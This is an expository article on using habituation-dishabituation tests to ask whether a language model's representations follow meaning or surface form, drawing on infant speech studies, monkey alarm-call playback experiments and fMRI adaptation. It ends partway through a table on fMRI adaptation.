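# Habituation and dishabituation as a test of whether a neural network's representations follow meaning or surface form

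## What the test is and what it asks of a network

A habituation-dishabituation test shows which stimuli a subject treats as the same when the subject cannot say so. The experimenter repeats one stimulus until the response to it weakens, then changes the stimulus and checks whether the response returns. If it does, the subject registered the change; otherwise, that response did not distinguish the new stimulus from the old one. Psychologists developed the method with human infants, field biologists then used it with wild monkeys, and a researcher can run the same procedure on a neural network.

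Suppose a language model (a neural network that processes text) is given "The lawyer sued the doctor" several times, and some quantity inside it shrinks with each repetition. The model is then given either "The attorney took the physician to court", which describes the same event but shares only the word "the" with the original, or "The doctor sued the lawyer", which uses the same words but describes a different event. The test shows which of these two sentences that part of the model responds to as if it were new.

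Surface form is the physical or written features of an input, such as its sound, letters and word order. Meaning is what the input says or refers to, and it can stay the same when the form changes. If the quantity stays low for the attorney sentence and jumps when the doctor sues, it follows meaning, at least for these sentences. The opposite pattern suggests that it follows the words. A jump for both sentences is what one would expect from a part of the model that is sensitive to the exact string. If the quantity jumps for neither, it could be following the topic, or it could have stopped responding altogether, in which case it would stay low for an unrelated sentence too.

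(Word order is part of form, so "The doctor sued the lawyer" is not a perfect match to the original even on the surface. A jump there means little by itself. The combination of that jump with a weak response to the paraphrase is what would be informative.)

### Habituation, fatigue and two senses of dishabituation

Habituation is the weakening of a response to a repeated stimulus that isn't caused by tired senses or muscles. *Habituation and Sensitization in Vertebrates*, an encyclopedia article, illustrates it with a cat that turns its head towards a ringing bell. After enough rings, the cat turns less often and less far. This would not count as habituation if its ears had stopped passing on the sound or its neck were tired. Physiologists can check the ears by recording from the first relay in the auditory system, where the bell still evokes as much electrical activity as it did at the start.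 They can check the muscles with another stimulus that normally produces a head turn of the same size.

Richard Thompson and W. Alden Spencer drew up the classic criteria for habituation in 1966. *Characteristics of Habituation*, a Florida State University course handout, condenses them to nine. With repetition, the response usually falls exponentially, steeply at first and then levelling off. It falls faster when the stimulus is weak or frequent, and it recovers if the stimulus is withheld for a while. In August 2007, researchers who worked on many different species met to revise the list. *Habituation revisited* (Rankin, Abrams and colleagues, 2009) substantially changed only a few of the items and added a tenth, on long-term habituation.

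Both lists include dishabituation, in a narrower sense than the name of the test suggests. *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness* (Lloyd, Medina and colleagues, 2014) gives a short version of the revised list, in which dishabituation is an increase in the response *to the original stimulus* after a different stimulus intervenes. For example, the cat has stopped turning its head at the bell, a mouse runs past, and the cat turns its head the next time the bell rings. Infant researchers mostly use the word for something else. *Individual differences in habituation predict dishabituation magnitude in adults and infants* (Cao, Cao and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the increase in response that follows a novel stimulus, and measures it as longer looking at the new display than at the last showing of the old one. Below, "dishabituation" has this looser sense, the return of the response when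 the stimulus changes, unless the word "strict" comes before it.

The test's name is therefore slightly inaccurate. The test relies on a different item, which appears in the 1966 list as generalization (habituation to one stimulus spreads to others) and in the 2009 list as stimulus specificity (it does not spread to everything). These are two ends of one scale. A useful term for a position on that scale is transfer of habituation, meaning a weak response to a new stimulus because a different one came before it. Specificity also serves the same purpose as the muscle check on the cat, because if a changed stimulus brings the response back, the subject was evidently still able to respond.

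Habituation should transfer more between similar stimuli, and Gershman (2024), in *Habituation as optimal filtering*, makes this explicit in a mathematical model. The modeled organism estimates whether a stimulus is strong enough to matter and responds according to the probability that it is. Repeating a weak stimulus makes the organism more certain that it can ignore it. This certainty carries over to other stimuli but declines exponentially with their distance from the familiar one, so the response to a novel stimulus is graded by distance. Strict dishabituation has the same source in the model, so Gershman predicts that it should rise and fall with the response to novel stimuli. Gershman notes that the choice of distance more or less builds in the grading. But distance depends on the space in which it is measured. "The attorney took the physician to court" is far from the original sentence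 in a space of letters and close to it in a space of meanings. In a test of meaning, the space is unknown, and the pattern of transfer provides evidence about it.

### How infant research made it a test of sameness

Listening has no outward sign as reliable as the direction of a gaze. According to the review *Speech Perception*, this is why how infants hear speech went largely unstudied until the 1970s, when researchers learned to tie sounds to something infants can control. In the founding experiment, reported in *Speech Perception in Infants* (1971), Eimas, Siqueland and colleagues used sucking.

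Each infant, one or four months old, sucked on a nipple wired to a pressure sensor. Sucking hard turned up the volume of a synthetic syllable, and about two strong sucks a second kept it at its loudest. Infants at first sucked faster to hear the sound, then slowed down as they lost interest. Once the rate had dropped by at least 20 percent for two consecutive minutes, the experimenters switched to a second syllable without a pause and recorded for four more minutes.

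The syllables differed only in voice onset time, the delay between the burst of air that opens the consonant and the start of vibration in the larynx. English-speaking adults hear "ba" when the delay is under about 25 milliseconds and "pa" when it is longer. Eimas and colleagues used six syllables spaced 20 milliseconds apart, from −20 (voicing starts before the burst) to +80. Some infants heard a change from +20 to +40, which crosses the adult boundary. Others heard a 20-millisecond change that stayed on one side of the boundary, between −20 and 0 or between +60 and +80. A control group heard no change, to check whether sucking rises and falls in cycles regardless of the sound.

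Sucking recovered when the change crossed the category boundary. When the change stayed within a category, the four-month-olds' sucking rate kept falling, and the one-month-olds' rate rose by an amount that could have been chance. Recovery was reliably greater across the boundary than within a category, and the within-category infants did not differ reliably from those who had heard no change. Each changed-sound condition had only eight infants of each age, so the failure to find recovery within a category doesn't prove that those infants heard no difference, and it is weaker evidence than the direct comparison between the two conditions.

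The design is what later researchers borrowed. Because the physical change was the same size in both conditions, the size of the change could not explain why one brought the response back and the other did not. The infants' hearing was grouping the sounds, and the recovery showed where one group ended. (One can still object that equal steps in milliseconds need not be equal steps for the ear. A test on a network faces a version of this objection, since two edits that look equally large on the page may not be equally large in the units the network reads.)

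"Ba" and "pa" mean nothing to a one-month-old, though, so the experiment concerns categories of sound. *Linguistic prerequisites in the primate lineage* (Zuberbühler, 2005) traces the monkey experiments back to Eimas and colleagues and describes how they went further by testing for meaning. A monkey might respond to the physical features of an alarm call, or only to the idea of the predator it associates with the call. Habituation can separate these explanations if two stimuli sound different but signal the same thing. Diana monkeys that had heard a male's eagle alarm called little when an eagle's shrieks followed, as the second explanation predicts. Those experiments replaced the long run of repetitions with a single exposure. The first stimulus is the prime, and the later one, to which the experimenter measures the response, is the probe.

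### Why habituation alone shows nothing about meaning

Even very simple organisms habituate. The worm *C. elegans* backs away from a tap on the side of its dish, but does so less often and less strongly as the taps continue (*Neuropeptides Are Involved in Elicited Reversal Speed Plasticity in C. elegans*, 2026). Gershman's examples include the sensitive plant *Mimosa*, which stops folding its leaflets after repeated touches, and the single-celled pond organism *Stentor*, which stops contracting.

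Slime moulds can pass much of the test without a nervous system. In *Habituation in non-neural organisms*, Boisseau, Vogel and Dussutour (2016) had the single-celled *Physarum polycephalum* crawl across a bridge of gel to reach food. Crossing plain gel took about an hour. When the gel contained quinine, a bitter repellent, the first crossing took four hours, and the cell crossed in a single thin strand. After five daily crossings, the moulds spread across the quinine almost as broadly as control moulds did across plain gel, though they were still somewhat slower. Boisseau and colleagues then switched some moulds from quinine to caffeine and others from caffeine to quinine, and the moulds showed full aversion to the new substance. After two days of plain bridges, the aversion to the original substance had also returned, fully for quinine and partly for caffeine.

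The slime mould has no neurons, yet its habituated response returns when the stimulus changes. A language model whose response weakens to a repeated sentence and revives for a different one does no more than the slime mould did. The slime mould result is informative mainly because the habituation did not transfer. Both substances are bitter repellents, but getting used to one did not habituate the slime mould to the other. Boisseau and colleagues infer that the habituation probably takes place at the sensors, before any stage where the two would count as one kind of thing. Similarly, if a network's habituation to a sentence does not transfer to a paraphrase, this suggests a process tied to the particular words. If it does transfer, the two sentences must share something the network responds to, and the experimenter then has to show that this is meaning and not, say, the topic.

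### The parts of a language model

Unlike an infant, a language model can answer fluently when asked whether two sentences mean the same thing. But that answer is new text produced in response to a new question, so it doesn't show how any particular part of the model processed the original sentences. To test a part directly, we need to know what the parts are.

The model processes text as tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. "Lawyer" may well be a single token, while a rare surname may take four. Each token is first converted into a long list of numbers that depends on the token and not on the words around it. The list then passes through a stack of layers, often several dozen, and each layer updates it. The numbers a layer computes for a given input are called its activations. A model with forty layers therefore produces forty successive descriptions of every token, and a researcher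 with access to the model can read all of them.

Most language models are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to take context into account. Each layer compares a token's numbers with those of the tokens before it, weights each earlier token by how well the two match, and mixes in information from the earlier tokens in proportion to those weights. This is how the numbers for "lawyer" at the end of "The doctor sued the lawyer" can reflect who did the suing. In a standard transformer, one sentence can affect the processing of a later one only through attention, so any effect of repetition must also depend on it.

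After the last layer the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. Next-token prediction is what the model's initial training consists of: an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the billions of stored numbers that determine what each layer computes, until the tokens that really do come next tend to get high probabilities. The standard measure of how badly a prediction missed is surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next:

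surprisal(*wₜ*) = −log₂ *p*(*wₜ* | *w₁*, …, *wₜ₋₁*)

where *wₜ* is the token at position *t* and the bar means "given the tokens before it". A token with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. If "The lawyer sued" has already appeared three times with "the doctor" after it, the fourth "doctor" will usually have a low surprisal. Surprisal is thus one candidate for the response in a habituation test, and it is the closer of the two to outward behaviour, like the infant's sucking. Activations are the other candidate, and they are more like a recording from the brain.

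In ordinary use, a model's weights stay fixed while it reads, so reading "The lawyer sued the doctor" five times doesn't permanently change the network. The repetition affects its response only because the earlier copies are still in the text, where attention can draw on them. Biologists usually class habituation as a form of learning, so one may reasonably doubt that this effect counts as habituation. Some of the classic criteria also fit poorly, such as recovery with rest, which has no exact counterpart because no time passes between tokens for a transformer. The nearest substitute is a stretch of unrelated text. These differences don't undermine the test, which needs only a response that weakens with repetition and a measurable amount of transfer.

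Because its weights are fixed, a network returns to the same starting state with each new text, which an infant or monkey cannot do. An experimenter can therefore give the same network the same probe with and without the prime and attribute the whole difference to the prime. Muscle fatigue cannot explain the difference, but something resembling fatigue might, because a layer's activations may shift as the text gets longer, whatever the text is about. A test on a network so needs its own control, equivalent to the infants who heard no change.

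The test may also give different, equally correct answers for different parts of a model. A layer near the input could still respond weakly to "The doctor sued the lawyer", which has all the old words, while a layer halfway up responds weakly to the sentence about the attorney and the physician.

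## The monkey playback experiments and what they show

Vervet monkeys in East Africa give different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. Tom Struhsaker described the calls in 1967, and in 1980 Robert Seyfarth, Dorothy Cheney and Peter Marler reported that playing recordings of them to wild vervets set off the right kind of escape even with no predator nearby. Leopard alarms sent the monkeys up trees, and eagle alarms made them look up or run into bushes.

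The escapes alone don't show whether a vervet connects each call with a predator or just has a fixed reaction to each kind of noise. Cheney and Seyfarth used habituation to distinguish between these explanations.

### Vervet monkeys: two calls for the same event

When female vervets find a neighbouring group encroaching on their range, they often give a long, loud trill called a "wrr". In about 45 percent of encounters, the groups exchange wrrs and nothing more. Other encounters escalate into chases and fights, and then the females often give a different-sounding call, called a "chutter". Both calls signal the presence of another group.

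*Function and Intention in the Calls of Non-Human Primates* (Cheney and Seyfarth, 1996) describes an experiment on these calls, first published in 1988. Cheney and Seyfarth played one female's wrr to a listener until she stopped responding, and then played the same female's chutter. The listener barely responded. For comparison, they habituated a listener to one individual's leopard alarm and then played that individual's eagle alarm. The listener responded as strongly as if someone had sighted an eagle. Habituation transferred between calls with the same referent, but not between calls with different referents. Cheney and Seyfarth conclude that vervets treat wrrs and chutters as roughly synonymous, much as English speakers treat "treachery" and "deceit".

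Their 1996 account gives neither the number of monkeys nor their scores, so it is hard to say how firm the result is. It is also unclear what the listeners had learned, because both calls in each pair came from the same individual. A monkey that keeps hearing one female announce a rival group, when no group appears, may conclude that she is unreliable on that subject. (The 1988 paper, *Assessment of meaning and the detection of unreliable signals by vervet monkeys*, was about both ideas.) This distrust would still depend partly on meaning, since a listener who distrusted everything the caller said would have ignored her eagle alarm too. But it would be knowledge about one caller rather than a general equivalence between two calls. Playing a *different* female's chutter after the wrrs would separate the two explanations, but the 1996 account describes no such trial. The response should stay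 weak if the monkeys treat the calls as equivalent whoever gives them, and return if they have only stopped believing one female.

Acoustic distance could also explain at least some of the contrast between the pairs. Fischer's *Primate vocal production and the riddle of language evolution* (2016) reports that when Tabitha Price and colleagues later measured the original vervet recordings, the females' leopard alarm was clearly distinct from their other calls, while the calls they gave to eagles, to snakes and in fights were harder to tell apart. The pair that showed no transfer therefore included an unusually distinctive call. Eimas and colleagues had avoided this problem with infants by making the physical change the same size in both conditions, which is harder to do with natural calls.

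### Diana monkeys: an alarm call, then the predator

Long runs of repetition are hard to do in the wild. Fischer, Noser and Hammerschmidt (2013), in *Bioacoustic Field Research*, recall abandoning many trials with Barbary macaques because the animals moved away halfway through the sequence. In a later attempt, most of the macaques hardly responded by the second or third trial. Fischer and colleagues caution against using the technique in the field at all.

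In the Taï forest of Ivory Coast, Klaus Zuberbühler instead played Diana monkeys a single prime followed by a probe. These monkeys live in groups of one adult male and several females with their young. Both sexes have separate alarm calls for leopards and crowned eagles, but the male's calls sound different from the female's. Without a prime, the females gave their own eagle alarm to both an eagle's shrieks and a male's eagle alarm, and their own leopard alarm to both a leopard's growls and a male's leopard alarm.

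The main experiment appeared in Zuberbühler, Cheney and Seyfarth (1999), *Conceptual semantics in a nonhuman primate*, and Zuberbühler sets out its steps in the 2005 chapter. The experimenter hid a loudspeaker near a wild group, played the prime, waited through five minutes of silence and played the probe from the same place. The probe was always the sound of a predator, and the response was the number of alarm calls the females gave. The three conditions differed in what changed between prime and probe. With an eagle as the probe, they were as follows:

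| Condition | Prime | Probe | What changes | Calls to the probe if monkeys follow meaning | Calls to the probe if monkeys follow sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Eagle shrieks | Eagle shrieks | Nothing | Few | Few |
| Test | Male's eagle alarm | Eagle shrieks | Sound | Few | Many |
| Control | Male's leopard alarm | Eagle shrieks | Sound and meaning | Many | Many |

The two hypotheses predict different results only for the test condition. In that condition, the females called a lot at the male's alarm and little at the shrieks, the same pattern as in the baseline condition. In the control condition, they called a lot at both. The corresponding trials with leopard growls had the same results.

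The control condition is what makes the silence in the test condition informative. Those females had also just heard a male's alarm and answered it, yet they still called at the eagle, so neither tired voices nor a general hush after an alarm can account for the result. The sound changed just as completely in the test condition as in the control condition. (The design has no condition in which the probe sounds like the prime but means something else.)

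The monkeys heard only one prime, so "habituation" here depends on what they took from a single hearing and remembered for five minutes, rather than on a response wearing down through repetition. This makes the experiment closer to a test of memory than the vervet experiment was. Using one prime also removes the worry that the caller lost credibility through repeated false alarms, because there was only one alarm, and the sound of the predator then seemed to confirm it.

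### Calls from another species

Diana monkeys often travel with Campbell's monkeys, whose males have their own alarm calls for leopards and eagles. Zuberbühler (2000), in *Interspecies semantic communication in two forest primates*, tested whether these calls would also work as primes. If they did, the effect could hardly depend on anything special about how Diana monkeys hear their own species.

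A response to another species' alarm isn't enough to show that an animal responds to the call's meaning. Zuberbühler cites an experiment in which captive ring-tailed lemurs looked up at the sky when they heard the raptor alarm of sifakas, another kind of lemur, for the first time. They couldn't have learned what the call meant, so they may have been responding to an acoustic feature that it shares with their own raptor alarm. The prime-probe design is less open to this problem because the probe is a predator's voice rather than a second monkey call.

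Zuberbühler used all four combinations of prime and probe:

| Prime (Campbell's male) | Probe | Diana monkey groups | Females' response to the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eagle alarm | Eagle shrieks | 12 | Weak |
| Leopard alarm | Eagle shrieks | 7 | Strong |
| Leopard alarm | Leopard growls | 11 | Weak |
| Eagle alarm | Leopard growls | 12 | Strong |

This arrangement is useful because it pairs every prime with every probe. If the leopard alarm were simply more frightening than the eagle alarm, or the growls less striking than the shrieks, a whole set of responses might be stronger or weaker. But only the relation between prime and probe can make each prime weaken the response to one probe and not the other.

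For each probe, Zuberbühler compared the matching and mismatching primes with a Mann-Whitney test, which pairs every group from one condition with every group from the other. The prediction was that the mismatched group would call more, and the test's statistic, U, counts the pairs that went against it, with ties counting as half. For the eagle probe, U was 21 out of 7 × 12 = 84 pairs, so the mismatched group called more in about three-quarters of them, where chance would give half. For the leopard probe, U was 26.5 out of 132 pairs, so the prediction held in about 80 percent of them. These are clear tendencies, but individual groups varied a good deal.

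Both tests were one-tailed, so only a difference in the predicted direction counted as evidence. This is defensible because the prediction came first, but it makes the threshold easier to reach. By the standard tables, the leopard result would still pass the usual 5 percent level on a two-tailed test, but the eagle result would not. The evidence for transfer from Campbell's calls is therefore stronger for leopards than for eagles.

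The groups were reasonably independent, because Zuberbühler spread the trials over about 50 square kilometres of forest and played a given pair of sounds to each group only once. But there were far fewer recordings than groups. The Campbell's alarms in a companion experiment, which measured the response without a prime, came from four males, and the leopard growls came from a sound archive. Zuberbühler acknowledges that playing a different recording in every trial would have been better. Fischer and colleagues explain that if 40 animals hear two recordings, the conclusion strictly applies to those two recordings and not to the kinds of call they represent. Testing more animals doesn't solve this problem. The crossed design gives some protection, because an oddity in one recording could produce the result only if it happened to match that recording with the right predator.

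### The same alarm calls with a different effect

The experiments so far changed the sound and kept the meaning. Campbell's monkeys provide something close to the opposite case. The male gives a pair of low "booms" before some alarm calls, when a disturbance such as a falling tree or a distant predator poses no immediate danger. Diana monkeys that hear the whole sequence don't give alarm calls.

Zuberbühler (2002), in *A syntactic rule in forest monkey communication*, tested whether adding booms to recorded alarms changes how monkeys respond. Diana monkeys heard the same five Campbell's monkey alarm calls either alone or 25 seconds after two booms. Seven groups heard each version of the eagle alarms. Those that heard the alarms alone gave eagle alarms of their own, and those that heard the booms first mostly did not. Every Diana male in the first set called more than every male in the second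 (U = 0). The booms also reduced calling in both sexes in response to leopard alarms, which nine groups heard with booms and nine without.

To test whether booms stop listeners from calling regardless of which alarm follows, Zuberbühler played the same booms before alarm calls from Diana males. The listeners called as usual. For eagle alarms, there was no detectable difference between the 10 groups that heard booms first and the seven that did not. The same was true for leopard alarms, with seven groups that heard booms and six that did not. The effect therefore depended on the combination of booms and Campbell's alarms. Zuberbühler suggests that callers of two different species might have seen different things, so the booms had no bearing on the Diana male's alarm.

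The monkeys wouldn't need grammar to respond this way, since they could have learned from experience that a Campbell's alarm after booms rarely comes with a predator. But they probably hadn't memorised each full sequence, because they also ignored eagle alarms after booms, which was probably an unfamiliar combination. According to Zuberbühler, natural alarm calls after booms sound much like leopard alarms, although nobody had yet analysed this systematically.

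The evidence again comes from very few recordings, with one male supplying the booms, another the eagle alarms and a third the leopard alarms. The experiment measured responses to the alarm calls themselves, with no later probe, so it didn't test transfer. It does show that the sound of an alarm call alone doesn't determine the response, even when the listener and the call stay the same.

### When only some listeners know what a call means

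In another experiment, monkeys with different knowledge heard the same sounds. Chimpanzees in the Taï forest hunt monkeys in the canopy, so Diana monkeys that hear chimpanzees usually hide and keep quiet. The monkeys call loudly at leopards, which rely on surprise and tend to leave once noticed. Leopards also attack chimpanzees, which scream in alarm when they see one. A Diana monkey that understands these screams should call loudly, as it would at a leopard, while one that doesn't should hide from the chimpanzee.

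In *Causal knowledge of predators' behaviour in wild Diana monkeys*, Zuberbühler (2000) played chimpanzee alarm screams to 34 groups. The group's male gave leopard alarms in 20 of them and stayed silent in the other 14. None of the males in the 15 groups that heard ordinary social screams called, while all 13 males that heard leopard growls called.

Males gave leopard alarms more often if their group lived in the core of a known chimpanzee territory, where they would hear chimpanzees most often. All six males in the core groups gave these alarms, compared with only eight of the 19 in the outlying groups. Zuberbühler also considered whether the silent males understood the screams but felt too exposed to call. Their silence was not reliably related to any of six measures of exposure, including height in the trees, density of the vegetation and distance from the loudspeaker. However, this check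 covered only 26 groups, which is few for six variables.

The prime-probe trials then tested whether the screams had led the males to expect a leopard. In 24 groups, the prime was chimpanzee alarm screams and the probe, five minutes later, was leopard growls. Of the 14 males that called at the screams, only one called again at the growls. Six of the ten males that stayed silent at the screams called at the growls. The males that had called at the screams behaved like 13 males that had heard growls twice, while those that had stayed silent behaved like 15 males whose prime was social screams, which sound similar to the alarm screams but don't signal a leopard.

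This is the best evidence in the series against a purely acoustic explanation. The acoustic difference between the growls and the screams was the same for males that knew about leopards and males that didn't, so it can't explain why the prime affected only some of them. All the alarm screams came from one master recording, but that matters less for a comparison between listeners, because both sets of males heard it. A weakness is that Zuberbühler divided the males by how they responded to the prime, not by a separate measure of what they knew. This matters for explaining why a monkey would stop calling.

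### Why the monkeys stopped calling

In the Campbell's monkey paper, Zuberbühler proposes that Diana monkeys give few calls when they hear a second leopard growl because calling is no longer useful. The group already knows about the leopard, the leopard knows it has been seen, and more noise could attract chimpanzees. If so, the quiet monkeys may be as alert as before.

This is a different process from losing interest in a repeated sound, but the main inference still holds. A monkey that keeps quiet about an eagle because its group has already heard the warning must somehow connect the male's call with the eagle's shrieks. In the control condition, a leopard warning did not keep the monkeys quiet when they then heard an eagle.

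A simpler explanation, which is harder to dismiss, is that a monkey avoids repeating the alarm it has just given. In the test condition, the females answered the male's eagle alarm with their own eagle alarms, and the usual response to the eagle shrieks five minutes later was the same alarm. In the control condition, they had given leopard alarms, so the usual response to the shrieks was an alarm they had not yet given. A monkey following this rule would produce the results in all three conditions without remembering anything about an eagle. It would only need to respond in the same way to the male's eagle alarm and the eagle shrieks.

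Seyfarth and Cheney (2003), in *Signalers and Receivers in Animal Communication*, discuss the psychologist Roger Thompson's closely related proposal that animals treat a leopard's growl and a leopard alarm as alike because they have learned the same response to both. On this view, neither sound has to bring a leopard to mind. Seyfarth and Cheney prefer an explanation based on stored information, but they concede that no experiment had yet clearly distinguished between the two explanations of why monkeys call.

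The chimpanzee experiment doesn't separate them either. The males that fell silent at the growls were the ones that had already given leopard alarms, and most of the males that called were giving theirs for the first time. A male could even have understood the chimpanzees' screams, kept quiet for fear of the chimpanzees, and then called when it heard the leopard's growls. A decisive experiment would need a prime that alerts the monkeys to a predator without making them call. If they still kept quiet when they then heard the predator, a rule against repeating their own alarms could not be the reason.

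The same difficulty can arise with a language model. If two sentences lead to the same next word, a test that measures only the model's prediction could show transfer between them even if the model has not represented them as similar in any other way.

The way vervets escape is better evidence against a fixed link between call and response. According to Seyfarth and Cheney, a vervet on the ground that hears an eagle alarm looks up or runs into a bush. One in a tree may run down and into a bush, and one already in a bush typically does nothing. The monkey may have learned a separate habit for each location, but it is simpler to suppose that it learns of an eagle from the call and then acts according to where it is. This argument doesn't apply directly to the Diana monkey experiments, because their measure was the number of alarm calls, and calling varies much less with the caller's position.

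### Association and information

Even if the monkeys do connect a call with a predator, they might have learned the connection in the way that a laboratory rat learns that a tone precedes a shock. Seyfarth and Cheney accept this comparison and make it precise. In the terms of conditioning, the call is a signal and the predator is the outcome. What matters is not how often the two occur together but how much the signal changes the chance of the outcome:

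informative value = *P*(eagle | call) − *P*(eagle | no call)

Suppose an eagle is present nine times out of ten when the monkeys hear the call, and one time in a hundred when they don't. The difference of 0.89 makes the call highly informative. If eagles were always around, every call would coincide with an eagle, but the listener would learn nothing from it. Seyfarth and Cheney add a second quantity, referential specificity, which is the range of things that set off the call. Suricates, a kind of mongoose, give their eagle alarm in response to only three species of bird of prey, but their general alert call in response to many sorts of predator and disturbance. Both calls may predict their causes equally well, but the eagle alarm leaves far fewer possible causes.

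An explanation by association can leave room for meaning, depending on what the animal associates. In one experiment that Seyfarth and Cheney describe, rats learned to press a lever for one reward and pull a chain for another. The experimenters then made one reward less attractive. The rats did less of the action that produced that reward but kept doing the other, so they had learned which reward each action produced, not merely that both actions were worth doing. In another experiment, rats learned to associate a tone with a light, and later the light with a shock. They also came to fear the tone, though it had never accompanied a shock. This kind of learning includes information about the outcome, and it can connect two stimuli that have nothing physical in common.

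Something similar could explain the transfer in monkeys. If a male's eagle alarm reminds a female of eagles, and shrieks do too, hearing the alarm should make the shrieks less surprising. Such an association between call and predator is one way a listener could come to follow meaning rather than sound, as long as "meaning" only requires that the response depend on what a call refers to. The association is a rival explanation only to stronger claims, such as that the monkey reasons about why the male called.

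Zuberbühler considered such a claim for the chimpanzee screams. Observers recorded only about six daytime encounters a year between chimpanzees and leopards in an area of roughly 30 square kilometres shared by at least 30 Diana monkey groups. Even counting encounters that nobody saw, this seemed too few for slow learning by repetition. But a nearby leopard is highly arousing, and Zuberbühler allows that one experience might be enough to teach a monkey the connection. The results don't show that the monkeys understood why a leopard makes chimpanzees scream.

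A more troublesome possibility is that the monkeys associate the two sounds directly. Males give eagle alarms when eagles are about, so a monkey will tend to hear alarm calls and eagle shrieks on the same occasions. Vervets' wrrs and chutters also tend to be heard together, because both occur when groups meet. One sound could then prepare the listener for the other without the listener thinking about what caused them. Language has the same problem, since "lawyer" and "sued" often occur together but don't mean the same thing. None of these experiments compares pairs of sounds that are heard together but refer to different things with pairs that refer to the same thing but are never heard together.

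### Arousal

Michael Owren and Drew Rendall, whose argument Seyfarth and Cheney discuss, doubted that the idea of information helps explain the calls at all. They pointed out that vervet alarm calls are loud, noisy and abrupt, which makes them good at grabbing attention and arousing the nervous system. Perhaps the calls change how the listener feels, and its behaviour follows from that.

Seyfarth and Cheney agree that alarm calls have this effect, but argue that it can't fully explain the responses, because a species' different alarm calls share the same arousing features and still lead to different kinds of escape. The priming experiments strengthen this argument. A leopard alarm is arousing, but it doesn't reduce the response to an eagle five minutes later, whereas an eagle alarm does. A single scale from calm to frightened can't explain why the same pattern holds when the predators are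 swapped.

Diana monkeys' own calls also seem to depend on the kind of predator more than on the degree of danger. In playback trials that Zuberbühler describes, experimenters varied either the loudspeaker's distance from the group (about 25 or 75 metres) or its height (near the ground or about 30 metres up). The monkeys gave leopard alarms to growls and eagle alarms to shrieks in every case, although only five to seven groups heard each version.

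The arousal account could still fit the playback results if monkeys had a separate emotional state for each predator, such as a "leopard fear" and an "eagle fear". A state that arises from a leopard's growl and from two species' leopard alarms, but not from anything to do with eagles, carries the same information as a label for leopards, so the experiments could not distinguish the two. Seyfarth and Cheney think that calls probably both affect emotions and provide information, and that the distinction may matter little once researchers understand the neural mechanism.

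They offer baboons as another example of an effect too selective to be explained by a change of mood. After a fight between two females, they played the loser a recording of her opponent's grunt, a call that dominant baboons sometimes use to make peace. She became more willing to approach that opponent and to let her come near. The grunt of a dominant female who had not been in the fight did not have this effect. If grunts simply calmed the listener, both females' grunts should have had similar effects.

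### What the caller means and what the listener learns

Biologists came to describe calls like the vervets' as "functionally referential", meaning that callers make a distinct sound in a specific context and listeners respond appropriately to the sound alone, as if it referred to something. Biologists can use the term without assuming anything about what goes on in the caller's mind. Even so, Brandon Wheeler and Julia Fischer proposed abandoning the concept in 2012. As Fischer summarises the argument, listeners would ignore a signal that wasn't specific to some degree, so the calls given this label don't differ in kind from other calls.

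Vervet calls are also less specific than the classic description suggests. When Price and colleagues compared only the females' alarm calls, a statistical procedure matched 98.7 percent of them to the correct predator. When they added calls from fights within and between groups, the figure fell to 71.4 percent. Vervets also give chutters to both snakes and rival groups. Fichtel (2020), in *Monkey Alarm Calling*, notes a similar overlap in Diana monkeys, where males' eagle calls resemble their calls to falling trees. Fichtel concludes that the original concept of functional reference is obsolete, and that listeners work out what has happened by combining the sound with its context.

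Most of this criticism concerns callers, but the priming experiments tested listeners. Fischer sees the continuity between monkey calls and human language in the listeners. It makes no difference to a listener whether a call is a learned name or an outburst of emotion, as long as it predicts something. So the transfer from alarm call to predator doesn't depend on the male meaning "eagle" by his call.

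The criticism does limit how precisely we can describe what the listener took from the call. "Eagle" is the experimenters' name for what the male's alarm and the shrieks have in common. The Diana monkeys' own category could be broader, such as "danger from above" or even "danger, but not a leopard". The experiments had only two kinds of predator, so they could show that the monkeys put the alarm and the shrieks on the same side of a two-way division, but not whether they make finer distinctions. Testing that would require more kinds of probe.

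Some researchers once hoped to do this on a large scale. Seyfarth and Cheney recall the idea of a "semantic space", a map in which calls lie close together if habituation transfers between them and far apart if it does not. With enough comparisons, the map would amount to a dictionary for the species. This proved impossible, mainly because few animal calls are specific enough. The grunt a baboon gives near an infant tells listeners who is calling and that the encounter is friendly, but it is hard to say what else it tells them. Such a map is much more practical for a language model, because sentences are far more specific than grunts and the model can be tested on thousands of pairs of them, whereas a monkey may lose interest or leave.

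## The same method applied to brain responses

A Diana monkey that stays silent at an eagle's shrieks may have connected them with the alarm call it heard earlier, or it may only be trying not to repeat its own alarm. Counting calls cannot distinguish these explanations, because a call is only the last step in the brain's processing of the sound. Neuroscientists have run the same kind of test measuring brain activity instead of calls. Their experiments are the closest precedent for a test on a network's activations, and critics have found several ways the method can mislead.

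### From behaviour to neurons

Neurons tend to respond less to a stimulus they have recently responded to, an effect called repetition suppression. In *Repetition suppression*, Barron, Garvert and Behrens (2016) describe the earliest report of the effect. A light flashed every two seconds while researchers recorded from a neuron in a monkey's inferotemporal cortex, a region that helps to recognise objects. The neuron's response weakened over 15 minutes of flashes and recovered fully after 15 minutes without them.

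Such recordings need electrodes in the brain, so researchers can rarely make them in people. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) instead tracks the changes in blood oxygen that accompany neural activity. It measures these changes in voxels, which are cubes of tissue typically about 3 millimetres across. Each voxel holds more than 100,000 neurons, and the scanner detects only their combined effect.

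In *fMR-adaptation*, Grill-Spector and Malach (2001) proposed using repetition suppression to get around this limit. Researchers call the effect fMRI adaptation when they measure it with fMRI. The steps are the same as in the infant experiments. If the signal stays low when one property of the stimulus changes, the neurons are insensitive to that property.

Malach (2012), in *Targeting the functional properties of cortical neurons using fMR-adaptation*, explains the reasoning with two imaginary voxels. In one, each neuron responds to images of a single size. In the other, every neuron responds to all sizes. Suppose that any image produces a total response of 9 units in either voxel, and that repetition cuts a neuron's response by a third:

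| Image | Voxel of size-selective neurons | Voxel of size-indifferent neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Small, first showing | 9 | 9 |
| Small, repeated | 6 | 6 |
| Large, after the repeats | 9 | 6 |

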